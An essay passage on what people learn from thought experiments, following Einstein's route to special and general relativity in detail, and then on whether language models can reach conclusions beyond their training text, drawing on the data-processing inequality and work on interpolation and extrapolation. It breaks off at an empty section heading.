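Aronowitz and Lombrozo conclude that simulation is neither inference nor observation. They hold that people can know an answer through simulation even when they cannot tell what the answer rests on, and that repeating the simulation helps them find out. In *Learning by Thinking in Science and in Everyday Life*, Lombrozo accepts that such simulations can be rewritten as arguments, but denies that they are only arguments, either in how they work psychologically or in how they justify beliefs.

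Other evidence suggests that the contrast between arguing and imagining is too sharp. Byrne argues in *Inference and Imagination* (2026) that people's ability to deduce depends on imagining possibilities. In her experiments of the 1980s, people were told that Lisa will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one. 96 per cent concluded that she would study late, but only 38 per cent did when they were also told that she will study late if the library stays open. The inference was as valid as before, but now people were thinking of a closed library. The extra sentence had brought out their knowledge that libraries close, and they used it to doubt a premise they had just accepted.

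This suggests a more modest position that both sides could accept. After tilting both glasses and opening their eyes, the participants can see that they tipped the narrow one further. They can now state this, perhaps for the first time, and use it as a premise in an ordinary argument against their earlier answer. They have received no new information about glasses since they sat down, so Norton is right that the content came from past experience. But he cannot assume that they already believed the premise, since they would have rejected it a minute earlier.

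Whether the result is new beyond the premises then depends on what counts as a premise. It goes beyond what the participants could have stated, and may even contradict it, but nobody has shown that it goes beyond everything they had absorbed from experience. Stevin's readers are in a similar position when they sense that his loop of spheres will not start turning. They have to put that into words before they can start counting spheres, and the resulting sentence is no more trustworthy than the feeling it came from. People have good reason to trust their feelings about pouring water, but less reason to trust their feelings about stones tied together, which few people have ever dropped from a tower.

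### Learning by thinking in people and machines

Lombrozo's review collects many cases in which people learn without new input, whether by doing thought experiments, explaining things to themselves, comparing examples or simply reasoning. In one study, participants judged arguments about logic problems without knowing that some were their own from earlier trials. They rejected their own invalid arguments about two thirds of the time. They already had the ability to spot the mistakes, but had not used it when they made the arguments.

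Lombrozo's explanation is that the same information can be easier or harder to use depending on its form. The numeral CXLVIII contains enough information to determine whether the number is divisible by five, but most people will write it as 148 first and look at the last digit. Thinking rewrites information in a form that other mental processes can use. She gives the example of a child who always checks inside a shoe before putting it on because the rest of the family does. Asked why, the child suggests that there might be a spider in it. If that is why the family started checking, the child has turned a habit into a true belief. But the child could just as easily have made up a false reason. Lombrozo answers that evolution, experience or design will have shaped such processes to follow the world to some extent, which is a reason to expect them to be somewhat reliable but doesn't guarantee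 that they are right in any given case.

Lombrozo finds a parallel in language models. In her example, GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, first answered that 420 is not 60 per cent of 700, then wrote out 0.60 × 700 = 420 and corrected the answer. The arithmetic it had written was now part of its input. Ben Prystawski and colleagues have a more general explanation of why such steps help. Suppose a model's training text often mentions a town together with its river, and the river together with the sea it flows into, but never the town with the sea. A direct guess about the town and the sea is unreliable. If the model writes the name of the river first, each step connects things that occurred together in the text. The conclusion was implicit in the training text, as Stevin's law was in his premises, and the written steps make it usable. Lombrozo does not claim that people and models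 do this by the same mechanism.

Putting things into words can also hurt performance. In a follow-up study, Ryan Liu, Lombrozo and colleagues chose tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate in words, such as learning the hidden rules behind strings of letters from examples. On that task OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model that reasoned at length before answering, scored as much as 36 percentage points below GPT-4o, which answered directly. People who learn such rules often classify new strings correctly without being able to state the rules, much as they can tilt a glass correctly and still give the wrong answer when asked.

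## How Einstein reasoned his way to relativity

Stevin's chain and Galileo's tied stones each fill a page or two, but Einstein's thought experiments were part of a twenty-year investigation, and some make little sense without the calculations he did in between. His special theory of relativity, published in 1905, deals with space, time and steady motion, and his general theory of 1915 adds gravity. Both theories contradict assumptions that nearly every physicist had held, so they are a hard test for any account of what people can learn from thought experiments.

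When Einstein was at school, physics had two successful theories that disagreed about whether steady motion could be detected. In Newton's mechanics, people moving steadily can't detect their motion without looking outside, a rule physicists call the principle of relativity. For example, a ball dropped in the cabin of a smoothly sailing ship lands at the feet of the person who dropped it, as it does in port. In Maxwell's theory, light is a wave of electric and magnetic fields that travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second, a speed written as *c*. Physicists took this to be its speed through the ether, a medium they thought filled all space. Someone moving through the ether should then find light faster in one direction than in another, and so could detect their own motion without looking outside.

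### Chasing a beam of light

At sixteen, Einstein wondered what he would see if he ran after a beam of light at the speed of light. In his autobiographical notes, written in 1946, he answered that the wave would stand still beside him, varying across space but not changing with time. He thought no such wave exists, because nobody has ever observed one and Maxwell's equations do not allow it. His third reason was that the runner should find the same laws of nature as someone standing on the ground, since otherwise he could tell that he was moving fast.

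Popular accounts usually present this as a refutation of the old physics. Discover's *All in Einstein's Head*, for example, describes a "direct conflict with Maxwell's laws", and Brown uses the case in much the same way. Norton (2011), in *Chasing the Light*, argues that the refutation fails because a physicist who believed in the ether could easily answer each of Einstein's reasons. We see no frozen light because none of us moves through the ether at *c*. Maxwell's equations, as physicists then understood them, do allow frozen light. In a beam travelling to the right, the strength of the field at position *x* and time *t* depends only on *x* − *ct*, which is also the distance from a runner who has covered *ct* to position *x*. The field at a fixed distance from the runner therefore never changes. And the runner can tell that he is moving because the light is frozen relative to him, just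 as a surfer can tell from staying at the same place on a wave.

The dates are also a problem. Einstein had the idea in late 1895 or early 1896 but did not learn Maxwell's theory until about 1898. The psychologist Max Wertheimer, who interviewed him in 1916, heard a much vaguer story. Wertheimer asked whether the young Einstein had already suspected that light has the same speed for every observer, and Einstein replied, "No, it was just curiosity."

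Norton proposes that the 1946 version comes from a later stage and was aimed at emission theories, which Einstein worked on for several years before 1905. In these theories, light leaves its source at *c* relative to the source, as a ball leaves the hand of someone on a moving cart. They respect the principle of relativity, since measuring a beam's speed shows only how fast its source is moving. But a lamp receding from us at *c* would leave frozen light all along its path, and nobody has ever found any. Frozen light would also be a static field that varies like a wave through empty space, which Maxwell's equations for static fields forbid. Those equations were the best-tested part of his theory, so any replacement had to keep them. Finally, a passing wave and a frozen one look the same at a single instant. Light has an intensity, a colour and a polarisation but no further property that records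 its speed, so nobody could work out what a wave would do next without knowing how its source had moved.

Norton's reading is a reconstruction. The best support for it is that Einstein raised the last point against emission theories elsewhere, in remarks that are otherwise hard to follow. If Norton is right, the mature version is an ordinary argument with premises from experience, while the schoolboy's version was only a sense that something was odd. Einstein's other work counts against calling that sense a first glimpse of the law, as a defender of direct insight might. At sixteen he also devised an experiment to detect the earth's motion through the ether, and he later spent years on theories in which light does slow down for a pursuer. Picturing the chase does not help the defender much either, because it ends with a wave standing still, which is a problem only on some theories of light.

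### The magnet and the wire

Einstein (1905) began *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* with the magnet and the wire, the case that Stuart brought against Norton. Physicists had known since the 1830s that the current in the wire depends only on how the two move relative to each other, but they had one explanation for a moving wire and another for a moving magnet. Suppose 10 centimetres of wire cross a field of 0.5 tesla at 2 metres per second. The magnetic force on the charges in the wire then produces 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 volts. If the magnet moves instead, no magnetic force acts on the resting charges, but the moving magnet creates an electric field of 1 volt per metre, which over 0.1 metres also gives 0.1 volts. The voltmeter gives the same reading in both cases, although according to the theory an electric field exists only when the magnet moves.

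Einstein didn't need to imagine much in the case of the magnet and conductor, because anyone could do the experiment. He deduced that measuring the current cannot show which of them is at rest in the ether. He then postulated that nothing else can show it either, which goes far beyond this case. Norton, in *Einstein's Investigations of Galilean Covariant Electrodynamics Prior to 1905*, points out that this relativity does not hold for everything observable in electrodynamics, at least if speeds add in the old way. The speed of light is the obvious exception. So Einstein was generalising from a case that was not typical of the theory he started from. He had some further evidence from several failed attempts to detect the earth's motion through the ether.

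*Studying scientific thought experiments in their context* uses this case against Norton's analysis. It argues that the thought experiment did not by itself give Einstein any factual knowledge of the world, and that we can't understand what it did for him without its historical context. Norton could accept the first point, since he holds that the knowledge comes from the premises. The second is harder for him, because Maxwell himself had stressed that the current depends only on the relative motion, and having two explanations for it had not bothered him. Einstein found this unbearable. An argument from the same facts to the principle of relativity can show how far those facts support the principle, but it doesn't explain why Einstein saw a defect where Maxwell saw none. Nersessian thinks that a reader who runs the case in the mind finds an asymmetry that no measurement could show, but this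 doesn't explain why Maxwell's readers did not find it decades earlier.

### Lorentz's local time

By the end of 1901, Einstein no longer believed that electrodynamics needed an ether at rest. He then had to change the theory without losing its many experimental successes. *How Einstein Did Not Discover* (Norton, 2016) reconstructs the attempt. The usual equations add up the effects of distant charges on the assumption that these effects spread at *c* through the ether. Einstein seems to have tried letting them spread at *c* relative to the charge that causes them, which leaves most of the equations unchanged. This came close but never quite worked. In 1952, he said that special relativity had been his entire life for "seven and more years". In Norton's account, Einstein considered changing the theory of space and time only in the last few weeks of that period.

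In 1895 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz introduced a quantity he called local time, which is the ordinary time minus *vx*/*c*², where *v* is the speed of a moving system and *x* a position along its path. He used it because it lets Maxwell's equations keep nearly the same form in the moving system. According to an editors' note to *Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, Einstein knew this work in 1905 but not Lorentz's later work. Einstein's new idea was that local time is simply the time in the moving system. If so, Maxwell's equations need no change, and light moves at *c* for everyone. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré knew the same formulas and gave the Lorentz transformations their name, but he kept the ether and, as Weinstein puts it, treated the transformations as formal expedients.

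The sources are too thin to show what prompted Einstein to take this step. Many people suppose that he was thinking about how to synchronise clocks, since he worked in a patent office that handled such inventions. Norton, in *Goodies*, suggests that two older results may have led him to it. One is stellar aberration, a small yearly shift in the apparent positions of stars caused by the earth's motion. The other is Hippolyte Fizeau's 1851 measurement of the speed of light in flowing water. If speeds simply added, light moving with a current of 7 metres per second should have travelled 7 metres per second faster than in still water, but the gain was only about 3. Using Lorentz's work, Einstein could have inferred from these results that events simultaneous for one observer need not be simultaneous for another.

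Textbooks have often credited a different experiment. In 1887 the American scientists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the speed of light in two perpendicular directions and found no sign of the earth's motion. Norton reports that the historian Gerald Holton's study, now standard, rejects the story that Einstein created the theory as a direct response to this result. Einstein may have encouraged the story himself by beginning his 1907 review of the theory with this experiment. The result would have been of little use to him during his years of work on emission theories, which also predict no difference because the source and mirrors in the apparatus move together. His 1905 paper mentions failed attempts to detect motion through the ether but names none. Such failures supported the principle of relativity, but they did not show that he had to give up absolute time.

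### The train

Einstein based his 1905 theory on two postulates. The first is the principle of relativity, which he extended to all of physics. The second is that light travels at *c* regardless of how its source moves. Together they imply that all observers in steady motion measure the same speed for the same beam. Einstein admitted that the postulates seem irreconcilable, since we would expect someone running after a beam to see it move more slowly. In a popular book of 1917, he used a train to show how both can be true.

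Let the train travel at 0.6*c*. Light covers 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), and the train covers 180. Lightning strikes both ends of the train at the same moment by clocks on the ground, leaving marks on the train and on the track. The marks on the track are 300 metres apart. A passenger sits midway between the marks on the train. Measured from the ground, she and the light from the front approach each other at 480 metres per microsecond, so they meet after 150/480 = 0.3125 microseconds. The light from the rear gains on her at only 120 metres per microsecond and reaches her after 150/120 = 1.25 microseconds. By clocks on the ground, the light from the front therefore reaches her 0.9375 microseconds before the light from the rear.

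We can find the time between the flashes on the passenger's own watch by imagining a pulse of light rising inside a very tall train. Seen from the ground, the pulse travels 300 metres along a slanting path in one microsecond. It moves 180 metres forward with the train, so by Pythagoras's theorem it rises 240 metres. For the passenger, the pulse goes straight up, also at 300 metres per microsecond, so the same rise takes 240/300 = 0.8 microseconds. Her watch therefore advances 0.8 microseconds for each microsecond on the ground, and the two flashes reach her 0.9375 × 0.8 = 0.75 microseconds apart by her watch. The marks are equally far from her, and for her the light from both travelled at *c*, so she must conclude that lightning struck the front of the train 0.75 microseconds before it struck the rear.

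Lorentz's 1895 formula already gives 0.6 microseconds for this case, and the full theory gives 0.75 microseconds (0.6 divided by 0.8). For a train moving at 30 metres per second, the time difference is about a tenth of a trillionth of a second, too small for everyday experience to reveal.

Before 1905, a physicist would have found nothing strange about the same train. The light from the front reaches the passenger first because she is moving towards it. Relative to her, it travels at 480 metres per microsecond and the light from the rear at 120, so she can correct for the difference and find that the strikes were simultaneous. Norton makes the same point about the light signals that Einstein uses to synchronise clocks. They lead to nothing new without his two postulates, and textbooks derive the same conclusion from the postulates without any signals. On this view, the clocks and trains showed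 readers that the postulates are compatible, and perhaps reassured Einstein too.

The argument view fits the train thought experiment better than it fits any other step. Given the postulates, the disagreement about which strike came first follows by deduction. Few people feel that they are seeing a law of nature, and most feel the opposite. A mental model based on ordinary experience gives the wrong answer, because speeds add in ordinary experience. Kuhn's account also fits in part. "Simultaneous" turned out to cover a separate relation for each moving system, much as "faster" covered two ideas for Piaget's children. But the Aristotelians could find the conflict in "faster" by thinking about a falling and a sliding body, while finding the one in "simultaneous" required the postulates.

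### The falling man and the chest

Special relativity conflicted with Newton's law of gravity, according to which the sun pulls on the earth instantly. Without absolute time, "instantly" has no single meaning for events in distant places. In 1907, while writing a review of the theory, Einstein realized that a man falling from a roof does not feel his own weight, an idea he later called the happiest thought of his life. If the man lets go of his tools, they fall beside him and seem to him to float.

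In his 1917 book, Einstein described the reverse case, a closed chest far out in space. A man inside would have to tie himself down with strings to avoid drifting to the ceiling. Then someone pulls the chest upward by a rope with constant acceleration. The floor presses against the man's feet, and heavy and light objects that he lets go of fall to the floor at the same rate. In another version, a physicist wakes up in the chest after being drugged and can't remember whether he is in space or on a planet.

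Einstein already knew that all bodies fall alike in a vacuum. They do so because a body's resistance to being pushed is exactly proportional to the pull of gravity on it. This did not puzzle Newton, and for two centuries physicists treated it as a lucky coincidence. One can deduce from it and Newton's mechanics that a man in a closed box who only drops things cannot tell whether the box is at rest in a gravitational field or accelerating through empty space. Einstein postulated that no experiment of any kind, including one with light, can distinguish the two cases. This postulate, the equivalence principle, goes well beyond the premises, since light could have behaved differently in each.

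Nersessian's account fits this case well, since she describes the outcome as a different interpretation of a known fact, in which the two kinds of mass become two manifestations of one property. Weinstein reports that Renn also treats the principle as a mental model that let Einstein simulate gravity with acceleration. But this model does not justify extending the principle to light. Einstein needed tests for that, and he could derive them with simple arithmetic.

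Suppose the chest is 22.5 metres tall and accelerates at 9.8 metres per second every second, and a lamp on the floor sends light to the ceiling. The light takes 75 billionths of a second to get there. In that time the ceiling gains 9.8 × 75 × 10⁻⁹ = 7.35 × 10⁻⁷ metres per second, so it is moving away from the waves and receives them at a slightly lower frequency, as a listener in a departing car hears a lower note from a siren. The frequency falls by a fraction equal to this speed divided by *c*, about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. By the equivalence principle, light that climbs a tower of the same height on earth must lose the same fraction of its frequency. No waves disappear on the way, so a clock at the bottom must run slower than one at the top, by nearly 80 nanoseconds a year.

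Einstein first predicted this shift in 1907, according to the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein. In 1960, 53 years after he deduced it from the imagined chest and the postulate, Robert Pound and Glen Rebka measured the shift in a tower at Harvard. Their result agreed with his prediction to within about 10 per cent.

### Half the right answer

Light should also bend. While a ray crosses a chest 3 metres wide, the chest accelerates upward, so the ray hits the far wall slightly lower down. For an acceleration equal to the earth's gravity, the drop is less than the width of a proton. By 1911 Einstein had realised that the sun might bend starlight enough for astronomers to detect.

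The size of the effect can be estimated from gravity at the sun's surface, which is 274 metres per second every second. The pull on a passing ray grows and fades along the way, but its total effect is the same as if the full surface gravity acted for the 4.6 seconds light takes to cross the sun's diameter. The ray therefore gains about 1,270 metres per second towards the sun, and dividing by *c* gives an angle of 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In *Propagation of Light*, in the Collected Papers, Einstein reasoned from the slowing of clocks and light near the sun and, with rounder figures, got 0.83. A centimetre seen from two and a half kilometres away covers about the same angle.

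*The Light in Einstein's Elevator*, on the physics blog Galileo Unbound, explains that cancelling the mass of a falling body in Newton's equations does not prove that light falls like everything else, because the mass of light is zero and zero cannot be cancelled. Others had applied Newton's law to light by assuming that it consists of particles with a little mass. The astronomer Johann Georg von Soldner did so in 1801 and found a deflection of 0.84 arcseconds, the same number that the equivalence principle gave when used alone. According to Jaki (1978), in *Johann Georg von Soldner*, hardly anyone cited his article in the following 120 years.

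The number was wrong because the chest describes only a small region, over which gravity is practically uniform. Following a ray past the sun requires fitting together many such regions, and Einstein tacitly assumed that they fit together as in Euclid's geometry. Nothing in the picture of the chest draws attention to this assumption.

By 1912 Einstein had reason to doubt that Euclid's geometry held near heavy bodies, partly because of his thought experiment about a spinning disk, whose rim measures more than π times its diameter. He lacked the mathematics for curved space and time, so he turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician. Grossmann introduced him to Bernhard Riemann's geometry and to tensor calculus, which later mathematicians had developed to work with it. In this geometry, a set of numbers at every point describes a curved space, and one can use them to calculate distances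 nearby. In Einstein's version the numbers also give times, and they replace Newton's gravitational force. He still needed equations relating these numbers to matter.

Einstein and Grossmann came close to the right equations in 1912, and Einstein's notebook from that winter contains equations very near those of the final theory. He rejected them, apparently in part because they conflicted with his expectation that space around a weak, unchanging source of gravity such as the sun would be flat. The outline theory that he and Grossmann published in 1913 used equations that worked only in some coordinate systems (ways of labelling places and times with numbers). It accounted for 18 of the 43 arcseconds per century by which Mercury's orbit turned faster than Newton's law predicted, and it gave the same bending of starlight that Einstein had predicted in 1911.

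Einstein then defended the wrong equations with a thought experiment about a hole, a region of space that contains no matter. If the laws have the same form in all coordinates, the same matter outside the hole is compatible with two different fields inside it. He concluded that such laws would leave the field undetermined, so he didn't need to look for them. Late in 1915 he realized that the two fields differ only in how the coordinates label the points, and that they agree on everything anyone could observe, such as which particles meet. He had tacitly assumed that a point in empty space has an identity of its own, apart from what happens there.

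In November 1915, Einstein returned to equations that hold in all coordinates. They gave the full unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds per century, and a bending of about 1.7 arcseconds for starlight passing close to the Sun. *Special and General Relativity*, his popular account in the Collected Papers, attributes half of this bending to Newton's attraction and half to the curvature of space.

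Astronomers can see the bending only during a total eclipse, when stars close to the sun become visible. An expedition set out for the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and Russia interned the German astronomers. If they had succeeded, they would have found twice the bending Einstein had predicted. By 1919 the theory had succeeded with Mercury but apparently failed with sunlight, where nobody could find the shift it predicted. The Collected Papers' *Introduction to Volume 9* calls this a tie, which made the bending of light crucial.

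*A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (Dyson, Eddington and Davidson, 1920) set out three possibilities for the light of a star seen at the sun's edge: no bending, 0.87 arcseconds if light has weight and Newton's law holds, and 1.75 on Einstein's theory. The best photographs, from Sobral in Brazil, gave 1.98 with a probable error of 0.12, meaning an even chance that the true value lies within 0.12 of the measurement. Those from the island of Príncipe, where cloud left only five stars to measure, gave 1.61 with a probable error of 0.30. A second telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian 0.87. Dyson and colleagues gave that result little weight because the images were poor and they thought systematic errors had spoiled them.

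Earman and Glymour (1980) stress that the results of the 1919 eclipse were ambiguous. Earlier that year the American astronomer William Campbell had reported that plates from the 1918 eclipse definitely ruled out Einstein's value. Someone who trusted the second Sobral telescope as much as the others would have had a hard time choosing between the two predicted values. Later eclipses and then radio telescopes settled the question in favor of Einstein's larger value, which is now confirmed to better than one part in a thousand.

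Norton's account explains this episode well. Einstein's 1911 calculation of the bending of light was wrong because, as in the rod and slot example, it relied on a false premise that had gone unnoticed, in this case that space is flat. The episode is awkward for the Platonic view. If Einstein perceived the equivalence principle directly, he did not perceive the curvature of space along with it, and that perception gave him no warning that his assumption of flat space was any less secure. A mental model of the chest does not include the half of the bending that the 1911 calculation missed. Einstein found that half with equations that he and Grossmann had to search for, using mathematics that other people had invented for other purposes.

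### Extrapolation and the choice of what to keep

To extrapolate is to apply a rule outside the range of cases that supported it. Soldner did this with Newton's law, and so did anyone who assumed that speeds add the same way however great they are. If a passenger on a train moving at 30 metres per second throws a ball forward at 20, the old rule gives it a speed of 50 over the ground. Einstein's rule divides this by 1 + (30 × 20)/*c*², which lowers it by about a third of a trillionth of a metre per second. Every measurement of balls and trains fitted both rules, just as every emerald examined so far fits both of Goodman's rules. But adding two speeds of 0.6*c* gives 1.2*c* under the old rule and 0.88*c* under Einstein's. For light in Fizeau's flowing water, the old rule gives a gain of 7 metres per second and Einstein's gives 3, which is what Fizeau had measured.

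Einstein extrapolated too. He extended the principle of relativity from mechanics to light, and he assumed that Maxwell's equations hold for observers moving at any speed below *c*. Together, these two assumptions conflict with the old rule for adding speeds, which depends on absolute time, so he could not extend all three. A thought experiment can reveal such a conflict, as Galileo's does, but it leaves open which assumption to give up. Einstein gave up absolute time. Lorentz kept it and gave up the principle of relativity, which he thought only appears to hold because we can't detect our motion through the ether. The Swiss physicist Walter Ritz kept both absolute time and the principle of relativity, and in 1908 he proposed an emission theory much like the one Einstein had abandoned.

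Some people think no language model could have made this choice from the texts of 1905. Einstein's reasons for it came mostly from outside his thought experiments. Maxwell's equations summed up an enormous number of measurements, and Einstein had learned from years of failed attempts how hard it was to alter them without contradicting some of those measurements. The evidence for absolute time, by contrast, came from slow-moving clocks and bodies, and would have looked the same if absolute time did not exist. This makes his choice reasonable in hindsight, but it was not a deduction, and Lorentz, who knew the same equations better than almost anyone, was never fully persuaded.

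For general relativity, Einstein again had to choose which principles to keep. He extended the equivalence principle to light and gave up Newton's law of gravity. He kept the constant speed of light only for small regions and, after 1912, abandoned Euclid's geometry. In 1911 he had assumed that, at the edge of the sun, light falls as it would seem to in an accelerated chest and space is flat, though he had tested neither assumption there. The first was correct, but he had to build the rest of the theory to find out that the second was wrong.

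## The argument that a model cannot go beyond its training text

Einstein and Lorentz worked from much the same equations but drew different conclusions, so what they had read did not fully determine their conclusions. Language models depend on text far more than either man did, and many people infer that a model can only output what was already in its training text. That claim can be false, trivial or interesting, depending on what "in the training text" means.

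### Five senses of "in the training text"

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) imagine documents about a woman called Mary who grew up in France, went to French schools, writes books in French and works in French-speaking institutions. None of the documents mentions her native language.

These documents may contain "Mary grew up in France" word for word, and "Mary spent her childhood in France" in paraphrase. If another document places France in Europe, a reader can deduce that Mary has lived in Europe. The reader cannot deduce her native language, since her parents could be Norwegians who spoke Norwegian at home. But most people who grow up in France are native speakers of French, so the documents support the conclusion that she is one as a generalisation. They do not support "Mary is allergic to walnuts", which is in the text only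 in the sense that its concepts are, because a writer could put it together from words that occur there.

Each of these senses covers more than the one before. In the deductive sense, any collection that contains Euclid's axioms also contains all their consequences, including theorems that nobody has proved. Only a conclusion that introduces new concepts falls outside all five senses, as Mendel's hereditary factors would for someone who had only counts of pea shapes.

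Models do more than copy and paraphrase. Researchers have made them reproduce passages of their training text exactly, but according to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), this is vanishingly rare compared with everything else they output. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, points out that a model can copy an answer only if some document contains that question followed by that answer, and there is not enough text in the world for this to happen often. He asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the others, and it answered that the table would tilt and the roll would move towards the lower side. The version of the claim worth taking seriously is therefore that a model cannot reach any conclusion that its training text neither implies nor supports.

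### The argument from information

The argument starts from the premise that a finished model's output depends only on the training text, the prompt and chance. Training and answering process these inputs, and processing adds no information, so the output contains nothing new.

The second step rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let X be a fact about the world, Y the text, and Z the output that a model computes from the text. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits by which reading Y reduces uncertainty about X. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Someone who already knows Y learns nothing more about X from Z, because Z adds only randomness unrelated to X. Y and Z together are therefore exactly as informative about X as Y alone, and Z alone cannot be more informative than the two together.

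Suppose a diarist records the result of a coin toss but gets it wrong one time in ten. Reading the diary removes 0.53 bits of the toss's one bit of uncertainty, and no reader can infer the result from it correctly more than nine times in ten. If a second diarist, equally careless, independently records the same toss, the two diaries together remove 0.74 bits, and when they agree the reader can be 99 per cent sure. So the limit on what a reader can infer depends on the whole collection of documents, which can be more informative than any one of them.

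Old books have no connection with tomorrow's coin toss, so I(X;Y) is zero and I(X;Z) must be zero as well. No processing of the books can therefore predict the toss better than chance.

The trillionth digit of pi is different. Few people know it, but it could not have been any other digit, so it has no uncertainty in the theorem's sense, and both sides of the inequality are zero. Yet a reader who finds a suitable formula for pi in a book can learn the digit by computing it, and a team in Tokyo computed pi that far in 2002. The theorem treats the digit as already known because, like the case count of Bar-Hillel and Carnap, it assumes a reader who has drawn every consequence of the text.

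Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this assumption is why the inequality misleads people about machine learning. Their main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It was given the rules but no human games, and it came to play better than any person. The rules and the learning method fit into a short description, while the finished network takes up megabytes. An observer with unlimited computing power could treat the network as nothing more than that short description, but anyone else would have to run the program for thousands of hours on specialised chips to get the strategy.

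They also tested when computation produces something worth learning. They took rows of 64 cells, each black or white, and applied a simple rule 48 times, in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Then they trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Under one rule, the models learned the pattern almost at once because it was trivial. Under another, they made no progress because the result was effectively random to them. Under a third, they kept improving with more computing power. The three rules are about equally short, so computation alone does not guarantee a useful result.

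A related claim is that a model trained on human writing can at best match the people who wrote it. Finzi and colleagues answer that predicting a text can take more skill than producing it. The author of a murder mystery may choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the name must work it out from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built a small version of this. A program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of odds for which symbol follows which, and the model saw only part of the table. The model learned to estimate the missing odds from the sequence so far, which the program never did.

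### What the inequality limits

The inequality does limit knowledge of contingent facts, meaning facts that could have been otherwise. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) applies it to numbers that a text only describes. If a report describes a year of sales only as rising strongly in spring, many different sets of figures fit the description. A model that has only the report must sometimes get the figures wrong, and the minimum error does not depend on the model's size or on the amount of its training or computation. This is right, but the figures were lost when someone wrote the summary, and a text can also include the whole table.

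The theorem does not limit deduction, because it does not count what follows from the text as uncertain. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) accepts that more computation can give better access to what fixed data imply, and that observation, intervention or independent checking can add new information about the world.

The theorem holds for people too. A physicist who stops observing and only thinks cannot gain information about contingent facts beyond what is contained in everything she has already seen, heard and read. Unlike a model trained on text, she has poured water and dropped stones, but this only changes the information she starts with, and the inequality still applies to her thinking. If the argument showed that models cannot discover anything, it would also show that Stevin learned nothing from his thought experiment.

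The inequality also does not stop anyone from stating a truth that their evidence leaves open. Someone who calls heads on a coin toss is right half the time. What Einstein knew in 1907 did not determine whether light obeys the equivalence principle, but he postulated that it does, and he was right. The inequality limits how often such guesses are true, averaged over all the cases the evidence allows. Someone who makes many guesses and tests each one can learn a great deal, but what they learn about the world comes from the tests.

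### What goes into a model besides text

The premise that a model's output depends only on its training text, the prompt and chance is false for most models that people use, because people grade the model's answers in a second stage of training. A doctor who marks down a plausible but dangerous reply may be drawing on experience with patients that never appeared in print. The prompt can also contain new facts, such as measurements that a researcher took that morning.

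A model trained on a proof checker's verdicts depends on more than the text, even though those verdicts add no information beyond what the rules of logic already determine, just as the digits of pi add none beyond its definition. Running a program can provide results that were also determined in advance, such as a sum, or measurements, such as the time the program takes on a particular chip. A model that controls laboratory equipment receives observations much as a human experimenter does.

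A defender of the argument can make the premise true by restricting it to a model that learned only from text and works without tools. The argument then holds for that model, as it does for a person locked in a library, but it gives no reason to think the same model would learn nothing from an experiment.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Another version of the argument is that models only interpolate, filling in between examples they have seen, and fail when they have to extrapolate. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* illustrates this view with a 2018 experiment by the psychologist Gary Marcus, who used only even numbers to train a small network to return whatever number it received. The network handled other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones.

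Whether a case lies between the training examples or beyond them depends on how it is represented. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so the network's failure on 7 was a failure to interpolate. But Marcus had written the numbers in binary, where every even number ends in 0. The network had never seen a 1 in the last place, so in that representation 7 lay beyond its examples.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) counts a new point as interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the existing examples. For dots on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. The definition extends to any number of dimensions, such as one for each pixel of a picture. For points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, a standard theorem implies that new points usually fall inside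 the hull only if there are more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* examples. With 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion examples.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same with real pictures. A trained network turned each picture into 512 numbers. When they kept ten of the numbers, chosen at random, at least 90 per cent of new pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures in all three collections they tried. When they kept thirty, the shares were 14, 0 and 1 per cent. So by this definition, image recognition programs that worked very well were extrapolating nearly all the time. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) notes that in models with fewer dimensions, only some predictions require extrapolation.

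This result refutes the slogan under that definition, but the definition misses what people meant by the slogan. If several dots lie on a circle, the rubber band around them forms a polygon, and every other point on the circle lies outside it. Along the circle, though, each new point lies between two of the dots. François Chollet, an AI researcher, suggested that this kind of interpolation is often the relevant one, since natural data tend to lie on curved surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, most predictions are probably extrapolation in the first sense and interpolation in the second, and models are probably poor at going beyond the surface.

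*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines the difficulty as how far the outputs of models of a given type can differ on an input at a given distance from the training data, when the models agree exactly on those data. This definition does not use geometry of that sort. For example, the old rule for adding speeds and Einstein's rule almost agree about a ball thrown on a train but differ widely for two speeds of 0.6*c*. Someone who considered both rules but had only measurements of balls and trains would be almost certain about the next ball and very uncertain about the fast case.

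The definition only works for a stated type of model, and this matters for the fourth sense of "in the training text". Goodman's green and grue rules fit the same emeralds, so the emeralds alone give no reason to prefer either rule. Anything that extends a pattern has to favour some rules from the start. Training methods seem to favour simple rules, which may be why very large networks often generalise instead of memorising. That preference comes from the network's design and the training method, not from the documents. People also favour some rules, and nobody has shown that their preferences always suit the world better than a network's.

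### Facts that no document contained

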